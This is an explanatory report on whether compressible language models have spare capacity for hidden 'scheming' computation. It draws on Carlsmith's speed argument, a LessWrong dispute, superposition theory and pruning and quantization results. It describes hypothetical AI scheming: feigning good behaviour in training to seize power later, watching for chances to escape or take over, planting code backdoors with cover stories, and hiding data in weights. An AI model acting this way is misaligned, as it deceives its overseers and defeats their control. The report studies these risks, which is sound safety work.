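# Does a compressible neural network have spare capacity for covert computation?

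## The argument from compressible networks to hidden reasoning

Engineers can often make a trained neural network much smaller with little loss of accuracy by deleting connections, storing numbers less precisely or removing whole layers. The compressibility of a network is how far a given method can shrink it before its error on given data rises by more than a stated tolerance. Some people infer from compressibility that large networks have spare capacity that could be used for computation which training would never penalise. They worry about covert computation, which is processing that serves an aim other than the trained task and does not show in the network's ordinary outputs. The extreme case is an AI that reasons privately about how to gain power while it gives its developers the answers they want.

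### How a network learns

A neural network consists of layers of many small units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the previous layer by a weight, adds the products and passes on the sum, usually after one more simple operation. *An Intuitive Explanation of Large Language Models*, an introductory essay, gives the sum for a neuron with three inputs: (0.9 × 0.5) + (0.3 × −0.4) + (−0.2 × 0.3) = 0.27. Neurons in the same layer can all compute at once, but each layer needs the results of the one before it, so the number of layers limits how many steps of reasoning fit into a single pass. The weights make up nearly all of a network's parameters, the adjustable numbers that hold what it has learned. A very large model may have a trillion parameters.

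A language model is a network that takes in text and gives a probability for every possible next token, where a token is a word or a fragment of one. Training reduces the model's loss, which is its average surprise per token. The surprise is −ln p, measured in nats, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. For example, the surprise is 0.69 nats if p was one half and 4.6 nats if p was one in a hundred.

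Gradient descent lowers the loss L by repeatedly adjusting the network's weights. For each weight w, the computer calculates the slope ∂L/∂w, which is how fast the loss on a small sample of data would change if w moved slightly. It then changes every weight from w to w − η(∂L/∂w), where η sets the size of the step, and repeats this many times on fresh samples. If the loss does not depend on a weight, the slope is zero and gradient descent leaves the weight unchanged. Many training runs add weight decay, which shrinks every weight by a tiny fraction at each step, so a weight that does not affect the loss drifts towards zero.

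Three common methods produce a smaller network from a large one. Pruning removes weights, neurons, layers or attention heads (the components of a language model that move information between positions in the text). Quantization stores each weight with fewer bits. Distillation trains a new, smaller network to imitate the large one's outputs.

### Scheming and the speed argument

The standard description of this hidden reasoning comes from Carlsmith (2023), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. *Scheming AIs* uses the word scheming for an AI that performs well in training in order to gain power later. Carlsmith put the chance of this at about 25% for a goal-directed model that is somewhat above human level, understands its own situation and was trained by ordinary methods. The main reason for worry is that, if doing well in training is a good route to power, an AI with almost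 any long-term goal has a reason to do well, whereas the goals that produce good performance without scheming are much more specific. Behavioural tests may not reveal whether a model is scheming, since a schemer would behave well on them.

That is why arguments about how much computation scheming requires matter so much here. The main reassuring one is the speed argument. A schemer has to use computation on reasoning that other models can skip, so training should favour a model that uses the same computation on its task.

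Carlsmith divides the extra reasoning into parts that take very different amounts of computation. Every schemer must first get from "I want this long-term thing" to "I should do well in training", which is probably not hard for a capable model. It must also keep checking whether the moment to escape or take over has come, which could take a lot of computation under close monitoring. Carlsmith compares this to choosing the moment for a crime in a surveillance state where the police constantly stage temptations. Some schemers might also choose to sabotage their developers' work while still under control, for instance by planting backdoors in code. They would then need cover stories that hold up under inspection, and the sabotage itself would often lose them reward.

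The counterargument is that simplicity may favor scheming. Many different goals would lead to scheming, so training can settle on one that takes few parameters to encode, while the intended goal may be more complicated. Carlsmith tried to compare the two effects numerically.

Suppose a network has 1,000 layers and no loops, and each input passes through fewer than 10,000 serial steps. (GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, supposedly had about 120 layers.) If deciding to play along with training takes at least ten steps, and the network starts its real task only afterwards, the decision uses at least 0.1% of the available computation. Carlsmith assumes that representing a concept such as honesty, or pointing to an existing representation, takes at most a million of a trillion-parameter model's parameters, or 0.0001%. For simplicity to matter more than speed, a 0.0001% saving in parameters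 would have to outweigh a 0.1% loss in computation, a share a thousand times as large. Carlsmith thinks it would be strange to expect this without further argument, and notes that other rough calculations in his report put the saving nearer to a hundred parameters.

The figure of 0.1% depends heavily on the depth of the network. At the same rate of up to ten steps per layer, a 120-layer network would have up to 1,200 steps, and ten of them would be about 0.8%. The calculation also compares a share of computation with a share of parameters, and nobody has established how to convert one into the other. Carlsmith called the calculation "very initial and hazy" and asked readers with better figures to improve on it.

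Carlsmith lists some conditions under which the calculation might not apply, one of which is that the model has memory. A model that could store the conclusion "do well in training" would not have to work it out again on every input. But storing the conclusion takes parameters, much as storing a goal does, so the model would save time by using more parameters. Gradient descent might also keep the stored conclusion, because it helps performance, and remove the goal that led to it, leaving a well-behaved model that isn't scheming.

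Parallel processing is the condition that matters most for compressibility. The 0.1% penalty for ten steps assumes that the rest of the network stops while they run. If the scheming reasoning ran alongside the ordinary work, in other neurons of the same layers, it would delay nothing. It would still occupy neurons and weights, and how much this would reduce performance depends on what else those neurons could have been used for.

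Even taken at face value, both numbers are tiny, and Carlsmith doubted that training is sensitive to differences of this size. Other factors could easily outweigh them, such as how large a scratchpad the developers give the model or how early they stop training. He calls this looseness slack. When a training process has a lot of slack, the arguments from speed and simplicity both lose force, and readers are left with roughly the probability they started from. Carlsmith's best guess was still that the loss of speed is the larger of the two effects.

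### From idle capacity to free computation

Slack in Carlsmith's sense is a property of the training process and depends on how hard training presses on small differences. The inference from compressibility locates the slack in the network itself. In its strongest form, the argument is that engineers can remove a large share of a network's weights with hardly any change in the loss, so those weights were contributing hardly anything to the task. Weight decay aside, gradient descent responds only to the loss. A computation confined to those weights would take nothing away from the task, and the gradient would not push against it. Covert reasoning could therefore run there in parallel with the ordinary work without delaying it, in which case Carlsmith's 0.1% would shrink to nothing and the speed argument would fail.

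This argument is stronger than it may look. The penalty for hidden reasoning doesn't have to be zero, only too small for training to register, and Carlsmith had already granted that 0.1% might be that small. Modest compression is also enough. If pruning can remove one weight in a hundred without measurable harm, then on this reading the network's spare capacity is ten times the share that Carlsmith assigned to the schemer. The argument also bears on the most doubtful assumption in his estimate, that the ordinary work has to wait.

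The argument is weakest where it infers that, because an engineer can remove certain weights, gradient descent would have left them available for another computation. The engineer removes weights from a finished network and only needs the remaining ones to perform well enough on a chosen set of data. During training the network is still changing, and every update may put those same weights to some use. Even if the inference is sound, it removes one obstacle to scheming without showing why training would produce a schemer.

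### A dispute about spare neurons

In April 2023 a LessWrong user called simon, who disclaimed any expertise in the field, argued in this way in a post titled *No, really, it predicts next tokens*. According to simon, training has optimised every part of a language model for prediction. A model can produce text in the voice of a character, or "mask", and a character can have goals, even dangerous ones. But simon thought it unlikely that a model would contain a separate planner, underneath the masks, that made its output deviate from the best prediction. This claim covered only models that learn from a fixed body of text, and simon was less sure about systems that learn by acting in the world.

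One objection in the comments was that a great deal of goal-directed processing could hide behind a very small error in prediction. Imagine a model that contains a paperclip maximiser, the stock example of an AI with an arbitrary goal, which tries to make as many paperclips as possible. At each token, the model has one chance in a trillion of producing a keyword that lets the maximiser take over. The maximiser runs all the time, but the model produces the keyword only when the maximiser finds an exceptionally good opportunity. The objection is right about the size of the error, since moving a trillionth of the probability onto a keyword raises the loss by about a trillionth of a nat per token, far too little to detect in any training run. However, the model still has to run the maximiser all the time, and the speed argument relies on the computation this takes.

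In replies defending the post, someone, apparently simon, asked how the extra machinery would arise. Gradient descent builds structures that improve the results as it adds them, so the machinery would have to help prediction from the start or appear by chance, and simon found neither plausible. A commenter then sketched an admittedly speculative route. Suppose the network runs two masks side by side, with a switch at the end that picks one of the outputs, and one of the two happens to be a paperclip maximiser posing as a language model. If that half has learned some patterns the other half missed, it improves the predictions and training keeps it. The reply was that gradient descent would keep the part that detects when that half has a good answer and drop the part that pursues paperclips.

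The commenter wrote that once the maximiser interferes only very rarely, the gradient against it is very small and the only remaining reason to remove it is to free some neurons, but "a large neural net has a lot of spare neurons". The commenter added that the same neurons might serve both the predictions and the maximiser, so training could not easily remove one without the other. The reply was that gradient descent checks everything for improvements, "reaches in and adjusts every weight", and does not leave part of a network blank just because the network is large.

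The reply is right that gradient descent updates every weight, but this does not show that every weight is in use. Each adjustment is proportional to the slope of the loss with respect to that weight, so a weight that does not affect the loss gets an adjustment of zero. The reply also contains a better argument. If a small change to a group of neurons would improve the predictions even slightly, the slope is not zero, and gradient descent will start making that change, whatever else the neurons were doing. Whether the neurons are spare then depends on whether any such changes remain, and neither side had a measurement of that.

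When asked whether part of a network would really stay blank, the commenter said yes, if the lottery ticket hypothesis is true, and described it as the idea that some parts of a network start out close to something useful and improve, while others only learn not to interfere. The commenter then gave an extreme example of encrypted code running inside the weights. The commenter also argued from distillation, in which training a large network and condensing it gives a better small network than training the small one directly. This counts at least as much against the commenter's view, because the additional neurons may have been useful during training even though the finished network can do without them.

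The parts removed from a network during compression may have been "spare" in several senses, and the fact that the network compresses well does not show which sense applies. Some parts may be redundant because other parts do the same work or can take it over, and this duplication helped the network learn or protects it against damage. Some may do work needed only for rare inputs, so removing them hardly changes the loss on ordinary test data. Others may be slack that gradient descent could fill with a new computation without raising the loss on the old task. The speed argument fails only if a network has enough of this slack to hold a schemer's reasoning.

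## Three meanings of spare capacity

When an engineer shrinks a network and it still works, the result is evidence about the small network, but the argument for hidden reasoning depends on whether the large network could have been doing more. People use "spare capacity" for both ideas. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey by Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), lists seven different quantities that researchers have called capacity.

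### Compressibility, room and slack

A network has no single figure for compressibility, because the result depends on the method, the data and the tolerance. *On the Steganographic Capacity of Selected Learning Models* (2023) gives an unusually explicit example. (Steganography means hiding a message inside something that looks ordinary.) The experimenters overwrote the last n bits of every weight with other data, increased n until accuracy fell by 1%, and counted n − 1 bits per weight as free. A tolerance of 0.1%, or a harder set of test questions, could have given a different number for the same network.

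How much a model seems to lose when compressed can depend heavily on the test data. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured how many facts of the form "USA, capital, Washington D.C." a language model can hold, and found about 2 bits of knowledge per parameter, even with the weights rounded to 8 bits. Rounding to 4 bits reduces this to roughly 0.7, according to *Saying, Not Knowing* (2026), a study of small, heavily quantized models that could still write rare words but could no longer define them. Someone who tested such a model only on fluent prose might conclude that 4-bit rounding does almost no harm, while a test of its knowledge would show a loss of about two thirds.

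A network has *representational room* for a new task if some setting of its existing weights would do the new task while doing the old one as well as before. Such a setting has to exist, but nobody has to know what it is or how to reach it. Two networks with the same architecture and the same loss therefore have the same representational room, even if only one of them compresses easily, because the definition doesn't depend on their current weight values. Compressing one of them can at most reveal room that both have.

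A network has *usable slack* if gradient descent, starting from the network's present weights and rewarding the new task, can reach one of those settings without raising the old loss. Usable slack therefore depends on the present weights and the details of training.

Pruning whole neurons gives the clearest link between compressibility and room. If a network works equally well without half its neurons, an engineer could keep those neurons, disconnect them from the rest, and use them to build a second, smaller network by hand. This proves that there is room for anything the second network can compute, but not that gradient descent would ever produce it there.

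Both definitions also leave open what happens when training does not reward the new task. Training does not reward a schemer's private planning in itself, so even a large amount of usable slack might stay empty or hold something harmless, like memorised text.

### The inference in five steps

Written out in full, the argument from compressibility to covert computation runs as follows.

1. The network compresses well.
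2. It therefore has representational room for a further computation.
3. Gradient descent can reach a setting of the weights that uses this room.
4. Using the room costs nothing in loss on the original task.
5. Covert computation would arise in the room and persist there, although nothing rewards it directly.

Usable slack is steps 3 and 4 together. The natural way to test for it is to retrain a network on something new and track its loss on the original task.

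Each step can fail while the others hold. The compression method may free up something that no computation could use. Weights that implement the covert computation may exist, but gradient descent may never find them. Or it may find them but with a slightly higher loss, in which case further training on the original task will move the weights away from that setting. Step 5 can fail because a computation that nothing rewards needs some other reason to appear. The conclusion could also be true without step 1, since a network that is hard to compress may still have room for covert computation.

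### Free bits that cannot run a program

Rounding weights from 16 bits to 4 removes 75% of a network's bits. Suppose the weights in one part of the network lie between −1.5 and 1.5. Four bits can represent sixteen levels, so an engineer can space them 0.2 apart and store a weight of 0.537 as 0.5. The other twelve bits only recorded where the weight lay between two levels. If the network works well enough without them, they can hold other data. In a network with a billion weights, that would be 12 billion bits, or 1.5 gigabytes. *Energy Considerations for Large Pretrained Neural Networks* (2025) reports experiments on a range of older and mostly small models, from linear regression to image classifiers, in which between 19 and 27 of the 32 bits in each weight could hold other data without degrading performance.

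A person with the file can read that message, but the network cannot. A neuron only multiplies each weight by an input, and nothing in the forward pass (the calculation that takes an input through the layers to an output) extracts the ninth bit of a weight and acts on it. Whatever the twelve bits contain, the weight in the example is between 0.4 and 0.6, so an input of 2 contributes between 0.8 and 1.2 to the neuron's sum instead of about 1. Over thousands of inputs, these errors largely cancel.

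The overwriting test also rules out a hidden program more directly. Accuracy stays the same when the bits are overwritten with arbitrary data, so their contents make almost no difference to what the network does on the test inputs. Coordinated small changes to many weights can add up to a real computation, but overwriting them would destroy that computation, so the bits that held them would not be free.

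Gradient descent makes little use of such bits even for storage. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained small language models on random sequences of tokens, which have no patterns to learn and can only be memorised. With 2,048 equally likely tokens, each token carries 11 bits of information, so a sequence of 64 tokens carries 704. They measured memorisation as the difference between this information content and the number of bits needed to encode the same data using the model's predictions. As they enlarged the dataset, the total memorised levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. (This is somewhat above the estimate of Allen-Zhu and Li; *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) gives a range of 2 to 4 bits.) Training with 32-bit weights instead of 16-bit ones raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter.

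Morris and colleagues define capacity as a property of the learning algorithm. They note that gradient descent may miss the best setting of the weights, so their figure is a lower bound on what the weights could hold. They measured something close to what this report calls usable slack, for memorisation and starting from an untrained network.

### Storing features and computing new ones

Room to store facts is also different from room to compute. The difference shows up most clearly in the theory of superposition, set out in *Toy Models of Superposition* by Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) at the AI company Anthropic. A feature is a property of the input, such as being written in French, and in this theory a network represents each feature as a direction in the space of its neurons' activations. A space with n dimensions has at most n directions at right angles to one another, but it has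 a vast number that are nearly at right angles. Superposition means using these nearly perpendicular directions to represent more features than there are dimensions. This causes interference, because a feature that is present makes others look slightly present too. The network can filter out most of the interference as long as few features are present at once.

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest possible case, in which two features share a single number h. Each feature is either 0 or 1, and h is the first minus the second. The next layer interprets a positive h as the first feature being present and a negative h as the second. It errs only when both are present, because h is then 0, the same as when both are absent. If each feature is independently present in 1% of inputs, this error occurs in 1 input in 10,000. If h represented only the first feature, the network would miss the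 second whenever it was present, which is 1 input in 100.

In this way, a layer can represent a number of features that grows exponentially with its width. Computing that many new features from old ones takes far more neurons. Adler and Shavit (2024) proved in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* that n neurons can compute at most on the order of n²/log n features for a broad class of tasks.

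The simplest form of the proof is a counting argument. If an architecture must be able to compute any list of m logical ANDs, each true when two particular inputs are both present, it needs a different setting of the weights for each list. The same m ANDs can be listed in m! (m factorial) orders, so the weights must hold at least log₂(m!) bits, which is about m log m. A network with a few layers of n neurons has on the order of n² weights. If each weight holds a fixed number of bits, m log m cannot exceed a constant times n², and solving for m gives the bound. For a thousand neurons, this is about 100,000 computed features, ignoring constants. The full proof allows the network to make some errors.

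Adler and Shavit also designed a network that comes close to the limit. Each AND gets its own random set of neurons, and the sets overlap a little. Every neuron in the set adds the AND's two inputs, subtracts 1 and outputs zero if the result is negative, so it outputs 1 only if both inputs are present. Other ANDs that share some of these neurons cause false signals, but averaging over the whole set makes those signals small enough to remove with a threshold. The basic design assumes that at most two inputs are present at once, and the number of neurons it needs grows exponentially as that maximum rises.

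In these results, weights are the scarce resource, so a layer can have room for another computation even when every neuron is in use, and looking for idle neurons is the wrong test. This changes how to read the LessWrong dispute over spare neurons, in which both sides argued about whether gradient descent would leave part of a network blank.

The bound is less useful for estimating how much room a particular network has. As Shi and colleagues point out, it applies to an architecture that must be able to perform any task in a large family, and a single task may need far fewer weights. It also covers only true-or-false features, and only when few are present at a time. Subtracting the number of features a language model already computes from n²/log n therefore doesn't give its remaining capacity.

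### Sharing weights, and why depth is separate

A schemer needs more complex computations than ANDs. *Circuits in Superposition* (Bushnaq and Mendel, 2024) extended the idea to small networks packed inside a large one, and found that the number that fit depends on how many parameters they have rather than how many neurons. *Circuits in Superposition 2* (Linsefors and Bushnaq, 2025) corrected errors in the mathematics. If the large network has D neurons per layer, each small network has d, and at most z small networks are active on any input, then roughly D²/(z²d²) of them fit, ignoring logarithmic factors. With D = 10,000 and d = z = 10, that is 10,000 small networks, compared with 1,000 if each had its own neurons.

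The packing introduces small errors because active circuits leak signals into inactive ones. An inactive circuit produces no signal of its own, but from the second layer onwards its weights pass this noise back to the active circuits. The typical error in this construction grows with the square root of the number of circuits, so adding one to 10,000 raises it by about 0.005%. Step 4 is therefore strictly false but very nearly true in practice, at least for a circuit that seldom runs. The sharing works only if circuits are rarely active together, so it suits a circuit that runs on every input much less well. The paperclip maximiser in the LessWrong thread ran all the time, so it would probably do better with its own neurons, but it would then again compete for space with the network's ordinary work.

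None of this adds sequential steps of reasoning. The small circuits in Linsefors and Bushnaq's construction have the same number of layers as the large network and run in parallel. A computation that needs 200 sequential steps, at one step per layer, will not fit into a single pass through 120 layers, however many weights in each layer are unused.

Sharing can also use up depth. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) shows how a network of width n can imitate a sparse logical circuit of width about n^1.5, with extra layers that clean up the accumulated errors. Shi and colleagues note that a circuit of depth L then takes 2L layers. So a network may have plenty of room for a shallow side computation, such as Carlsmith's ten steps, but none for a long plan. A network can be compressed by removing a third of the neurons in every layer or a third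 of the layers, but only success at the second suggests that it has serial steps to spare.

### What small networks learn in training

People designed these constructions by hand, and a proof that good weights exist doesn't guarantee that training will find them. In *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation*, Adler, Alistarh and Shavit (2025) looked for something like the random sets of neurons in networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. In one experiment, a network with 16 neurons had to learn whether at least one of eight ANDs was true. Although it had enough neurons to use a separate one for each AND, it learned overlapping sets. One AND used six neurons and another used four, with two neurons in common. They suspect that many more weight settings have overlaps than don't, so gradient descent is more likely to end up in one that does.

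That supports step 3, but a harder series of tests counts against it. In those tests, each AND combined four inputs, and the networks had 16, 32 or 64 neurons. Errors on the training data began to appear when the number of ANDs reached the number of neurons. For 64 neurons, n²/log n is nearly 700. I don't put much weight on the exact ratio, because the formula leaves out constants and applies to a somewhat different task, but training seems to have run out of usable capacity long before the theoretical limit.

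The training objective also matters. In *Compressed Computation under $L^4$ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) trained a network with 50 neurons to compute 100 simple functions, one for each input. Each function returns its input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Each input was nonzero only 2% of the time. When trained to reduce the square of its errors, the network learned half the functions perfectly and ignored the others. When trained to reduce the fourth power, which gives large errors more weight, it learned all 100 about equally well. Each function used five to seven neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve functions.

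It is unclear whether training on squared error failed to find the shared solution or whether that solution simply didn't have a lower error, since sharing adds small errors to the many outputs that should be zero. An earlier version of the experiment also seemed to show sharing under squared error, but other researchers traced the improvement to a shortcut connection in the network. Language models are trained on a different measure, surprise per token, so the result doesn't directly apply to them.

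Gradient descent can use a good deal of unused capacity if the training method is designed for it. Cheung, Terekhov and colleagues (2019), in *Superposition of many models into one*, stored many models in one set of weights with a method that retrieves each one separately. Each model could go through thousands of training steps without significantly disturbing the others. They present this as the counterpart of compression, since it uses spare capacity during training instead of removing it afterwards. Ordinary training includes no such method for keeping models separate.

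### A full layer that can take on new work

Low-order bits make a network compressible without giving it room to compute. An experiment in *Compressed Computation* (Newgas, 2025) provides the opposite case, a network that resists compression and can still do more. The network had 100 inputs, three of them on at a time, and had to compute the AND of all 4,950 pairs with 1,000 neurons. Training found a solution in which every neuron contributes to every output, quite unlike the hand-built solutions. Networks with fewer neurons made larger errors, so no neurons can be pruned under a strict error tolerance.

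Each neuron in this solution gives every input one of two weights, typically about 0.1 or −0.25. For any pair of inputs, the neurons therefore fall into four groups. Newgas's table gives the output of a neuron in each group, ignoring interference from the other inputs and assuming the neuron adds a constant 0.05.

| First input | Second input | A: both weights positive | B: only first positive | C: only second positive | D: both negative |
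|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.15 | 0 | 0.15 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The next layer computes AND as 4(A + D − B − C), which is 1 in the bottom row and 0 in the others. It could instead compute "exactly one of the two" from the same neurons, as (20/3)(B + C − 2D). Any other function of the two inputs can be computed in the same way, without changing the hidden layer's weights.

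The new task still needs weights to read the answer out. Reading out all 4,950 pairs takes one weight per neuron for each pair, or nearly five million weights, while the hidden layer has only 100,000 weights. In a finished network, the readout would have to use weights that are already there. But a covert computation might need only a few such outputs. A language model that can predict what people will do, including people who deceive each other, probably has many of the features that a schemer would use, because they reduce the loss. Pruning tests would count the capacity those features use as fully occupied.

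That a function is readable in this way is weak evidence that the network uses it. Shi and colleagues report that suitable random layers make the AND of every pair of inputs readable without any training. To show that a network relies on such a function, an experimenter has to interfere with the function and see whether the network's behaviour changes.

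## What pruning and quantization measure

Step 1 of the argument, that the network compresses well, is the one engineers routinely test. The figure they get depends on the tolerance and the test data, and also on how they choose what to remove, whether they retrain afterwards, and which data guides the compression.

### Three ways to shrink a finished network

Pruning scores each weight by estimating how much its removal would harm the network's performance. The simplest score is the weight's absolute value. To prune 30% of the weights, an engineer sets the lowest-scoring 30% to zero and can then retrain the remaining weights.

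A small weight on a large input may matter more than a large weight on a small one. A weight of 0.01 on an input of 100 adds 1 to a neuron's sum, while a weight of 0.5 on an input of 0.1 adds only 0.05. The popular pruning method Wanda therefore scores each weight by multiplying its size by the typical size of its input, measured on a small sample of text called calibration data. Another method, SparseGPT, also uses calibration data to adjust the remaining weights to compensate for the removed ones.

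Quantization begins with a choice of step size. With 4 bits, a simple scheme stores each weight as a whole number of steps from −7 to 7. If the largest weight feeding a neuron is 2.1, the step is 2.1/7 = 0.3, so a weight of 0.5 becomes 2 steps, or 0.6, and a weight of 0.1 becomes zero. One unusually large weight can make the rounding much coarser for the others. If the largest were 7, the step would be 1 and every weight between −0.5 and 0.5 would become zero. Many schemes therefore use a separate step for each small group of weights, such as 128.

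Factorisation replaces a large table of weights with the product of two thin ones. A 4,000 by 4,000 table holds 16 million weights. A 4,000 by 500 table and a 500 by 4,000 table hold 4 million in total, and their product can reproduce the original well if its rows are mostly mixtures of 500 patterns.

These methods exploit different properties of a network, so one can fail where a combination succeeds. In *Compression Trinity*, a doctoral thesis, Mozaffari (2026) gives figures for LLaMA-2-7B, a model from the company Meta that averaged 54.6% on eight tests before compression. Rounding to 4 bits left it at 53.6%. Removing two of every four consecutive weights, a pattern that some chips can exploit, left it at 48.6%. Making the model eight times smaller by rounding alone or by pruning alone brought it down to about 31%, close to guessing. Combining 4-bit weights with the removal of half the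 weights gave the same nominal eightfold reduction and kept 52.4%. (The true reduction is smaller, because the file also has to record which weights survived. That takes up to one bit per original weight and brings the ratio down to about five.)

*From LLMs to LRMs* (2026), a study of pruned reasoning models, found that pruned models recover best when retrained on their original data. A model that recovers this way may have relearned what the removed weights used to do. Its score after retraining shows what a smaller network can learn from that starting point, but is weak evidence of whether the removed weights were idle.

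### Calibration data decides which weights look spare

The choice of calibration text can determine whether a pruned model can still write programs. Xu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Calibration for High-Sparsity LLM Pruning*, used SparseGPT to remove 60% of the weights of LLaMA-3.1-8B, without retraining. Every run used 128 calibration passages of 2,048 tokens, and only the kind of text varied. With C4, a standard collection of web pages, the pruned model kept 61% of its original score on general language tasks but 0.4% of its score on programming. With equal parts of general text, common-sense questions, code and mathematics, it kept 60% of the general score and 52% of the programming score.

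A tester could easily have missed this, because the pruned models' accuracy on two common-sense benchmarks differed by less than three points across four calibration sets.

Many of the weights that seemed dispensable when pruning was calibrated on web pages (C4) were evidently needed for programming. Part of the gap between C4 and the mixture may instead come from how SparseGPT adjusts the remaining weights, because Wanda, which leaves them unchanged, kept 1.3% of the programming score with C4 and only 14.7% with the mixture. Under SparseGPT, the mixture's lead over C4, averaged over four abilities, grew from 4.6 points with 30% of the weights removed to 18.8 points with 60% removed.

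The amount of calibration text an engineer needs varies. In *SlimLLM* (2025), going from one sample to 32 lowered a pruned model's loss on Wikipedia text by about 0.44 nats per token. But *Structural Pruning of Large Vision Language Models* (2026) reports that 1 to 50 samples gave much the same result for a model that handles both images and text. Which data is used can also matter. *From LLMs to LRMs* found that the pruning method SliceGPT was very sensitive to this choice, while another method, ShortGPT, was fairly stable.

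### How far current models compress

Cheng, Wu and colleagues reported the broadest recent measurements in *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (October 2026). They compressed public language models with up to 32 billion parameters and measured the loss on worked solutions to problems in mathematics, programming and question answering. They deliberately used simple methods, removing the smallest weights across the whole network and rounding each weight to the nearest quantization step, without retraining.

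At 8 and 6 bits, every model's loss stayed within 0.01 nats of its original value. Below 6 bits, the change in loss varied greatly between models. The table gives the rise in loss on mathematics, in nats per token, for six of them.

| Model | 30% of weights removed | 50% removed | 4 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-32B | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.04 | 0.68 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.16 | 4.70 |
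| Qwen3-14B | 0.06 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 9.30 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.00 | 1.31 | 0.13 | 10.73 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 0.68 | 17.10 | 0.40 | 20.19 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 4.04 | 15.21 | 0.33 | 18.46 |

Guessing uniformly among 250,000 tokens gives a loss of 12.4 nats per token, so a model whose loss rises by 15 nats does worse than uniform guessing. Rounding to 3 bits severely degraded 12 of the 14 models tested. At the other extreme, OLMo-3-32B's loss rose by at most 0.63 nats on any of the three abilities after 70% of its weights were removed.

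A model's family mattered more than its size, though Cheng and colleagues did not establish which part of the training recipe was responsible. Gemma-3-27B is more than twice as large as Gemma-3-12B, yet it lost about six times as much when 30% of its weights were removed. Anyone who argues that large models in general have a third of their weights to spare would have to explain the Gemma results.

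Some of this fragility comes from the pruning method. When Cheng and colleagues removed half the weights of Gemma-3-4B by size, the loss on mathematics rose by 7.0 nats. When they scored the weights with Wanda instead, it rose by 0.48 nats. The two figures are not quite comparable, because their version of Wanda did not prune the tables that convert tokens to numbers, but the same model can still appear ruined or only somewhat damaged depending on the method.

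Pruning sometimes lowered the loss on question answering. Removing 30% of Qwen3-4B's weights lowered it by 0.79 nats. This alone doesn't show that the removed weights were harming the model, because loss on a small set of reference answers can fall without the model answering more questions correctly. In the four pruned versions of OLMo-3-32B whose loss on these questions fell, the share of exactly correct answers did not rise.

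Cheng and colleagues also fitted a formula to the damage from pruning. If r is the share of weights removed, the rise in loss is roughly

ΔL = A × (r/0.3)^γ

where A is the rise at 30% and depends on the model. For mathematics in the Pythia models, a family of open models built for research, the exponent γ was 3.75. Removing 10% of the weights would then cost (1/3)^3.75, or 1.6%, of what removing 30% costs. So the first weights to go can look free even if the network has no separate reserve of unused ones. The damage starts immediately and is at first too small to measure. The formula assumes this smooth shape and was fitted only between 10% and 40%, so it can't rule out a small reserve, but the data don't require one either.

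The formula predicts reliably only under conditions close to those it was fitted on. For Pythia checkpoints not used in the fitting, its predictions of the rise in loss were off by an average of 0.07 nats for mathematics and 0.10 nats for code. With the same coefficients, the errors on another model family were 0.4 to 1.9 nats. Question answering followed no common curve.

### Effective parameter count

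A different line of research compresses models from the start of training. Frantar, Evci and colleagues (2025), in *Compression Scaling Laws*, trained language models whose weights were rounded or partly zero throughout. During training, the computer keeps a precise copy of every weight, uses the compressed version to make predictions, and applies the gradient to the precise copy as if no compression had taken place. The resulting losses fit the formula

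L = a/(N × eff)^b + c/D^d + e

where N is the number of parameters and D the amount of training data. The constants a, b, c, d and e come from the fit, with e the part of the loss that no amount of scale removes. The multiplier eff depends on the type of compression and equals 1 for an ordinary model. The product N × eff is the effective parameter count.

For 4-bit weights the multiplier is 0.923. A model with one billion 4-bit parameters should therefore reach the same loss as a model with 923 million 16-bit parameters trained on the same data. The 4-bit model takes 0.5 gigabytes to store, compared with 1.85 gigabytes for the 16-bit model. With 2-bit weights the equivalent is 702 million parameters, and with 1-bit weights it is 466 million. Keeping half the weights at zero gives a multiplier of 0.871, and keeping three quarters at zero gives 0.622.

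The 0.871 multiplier compares two separately trained models, so it doesn't show that half of an ordinary network's weights contribute only 13% of its capacity. Training could determine which connections the sparse model kept and then fit those connections to the task. The ordinary model was never trained with half its weights removed, and its knowledge may be spread across all of them.

The difference is greatest at low precision. Plain rounding to 3 bits ruined most of the finished models in the October 2026 study, while Frantar and colleagues trained models with 1-bit weights without instability. Good low-precision networks exist, but rounding a finished high-precision network usually doesn't produce one.

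In *Unified Scaling Laws for Compressed Representations*, Panferov, Volkova and colleagues (2025) trained models of 30 to 200 million parameters in many compressed formats. They found that the multiplier can be predicted from how accurately a format stores random numbers drawn from a bell curve, and that the multipliers of combined formats can be multiplied together. If that holds for the figures above, a model trained with 4-bit weights, half of them zero, would have an effective count of 0.923 × 0.871, or about 80% of its parameters. An engineer can calculate the storage error without examining any language model, so the multiplier is a property of the number format and cannot be used to measure what a particular trained network has left unused.

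The scaling law is also some evidence against spare capacity. Frantar and colleagues report only multipliers below 1, and the first term of the formula keeps shrinking as N grows. In a model that follows this law, extra parameters always lower the attainable loss a little, so giving some of them up always raises it.

### Compression without idle weights

Wide networks can be compressible for a reason unrelated to what they learned. In *Theoretical Compression Bounds for Wide Multilayer Perceptrons*, El Cheairi, Gamarnik and Mazumder (2025) proved, without assumptions about the data, that simple layered networks can keep competitive performance after their trained weights are pruned or rounded. In their experiments, the error from removing a fixed share of the weights fell as the networks got wider.

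Their proof replaces weights with random values. A weight of 0.3, for example, might become 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise, so its average is still 0.3. Because the average change in the weight is zero, the part of the change in loss that is proportional to it also averages to zero, leaving a smaller term that depends on the square of the change. At each step the procedure picks the weight for which this term is smallest. If the resulting random networks have a low loss on average, at least one of them must have a loss that low.

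Under this argument, a network can be compressible even if every weight contributes to every output, because the many small errors from compression partly cancel.

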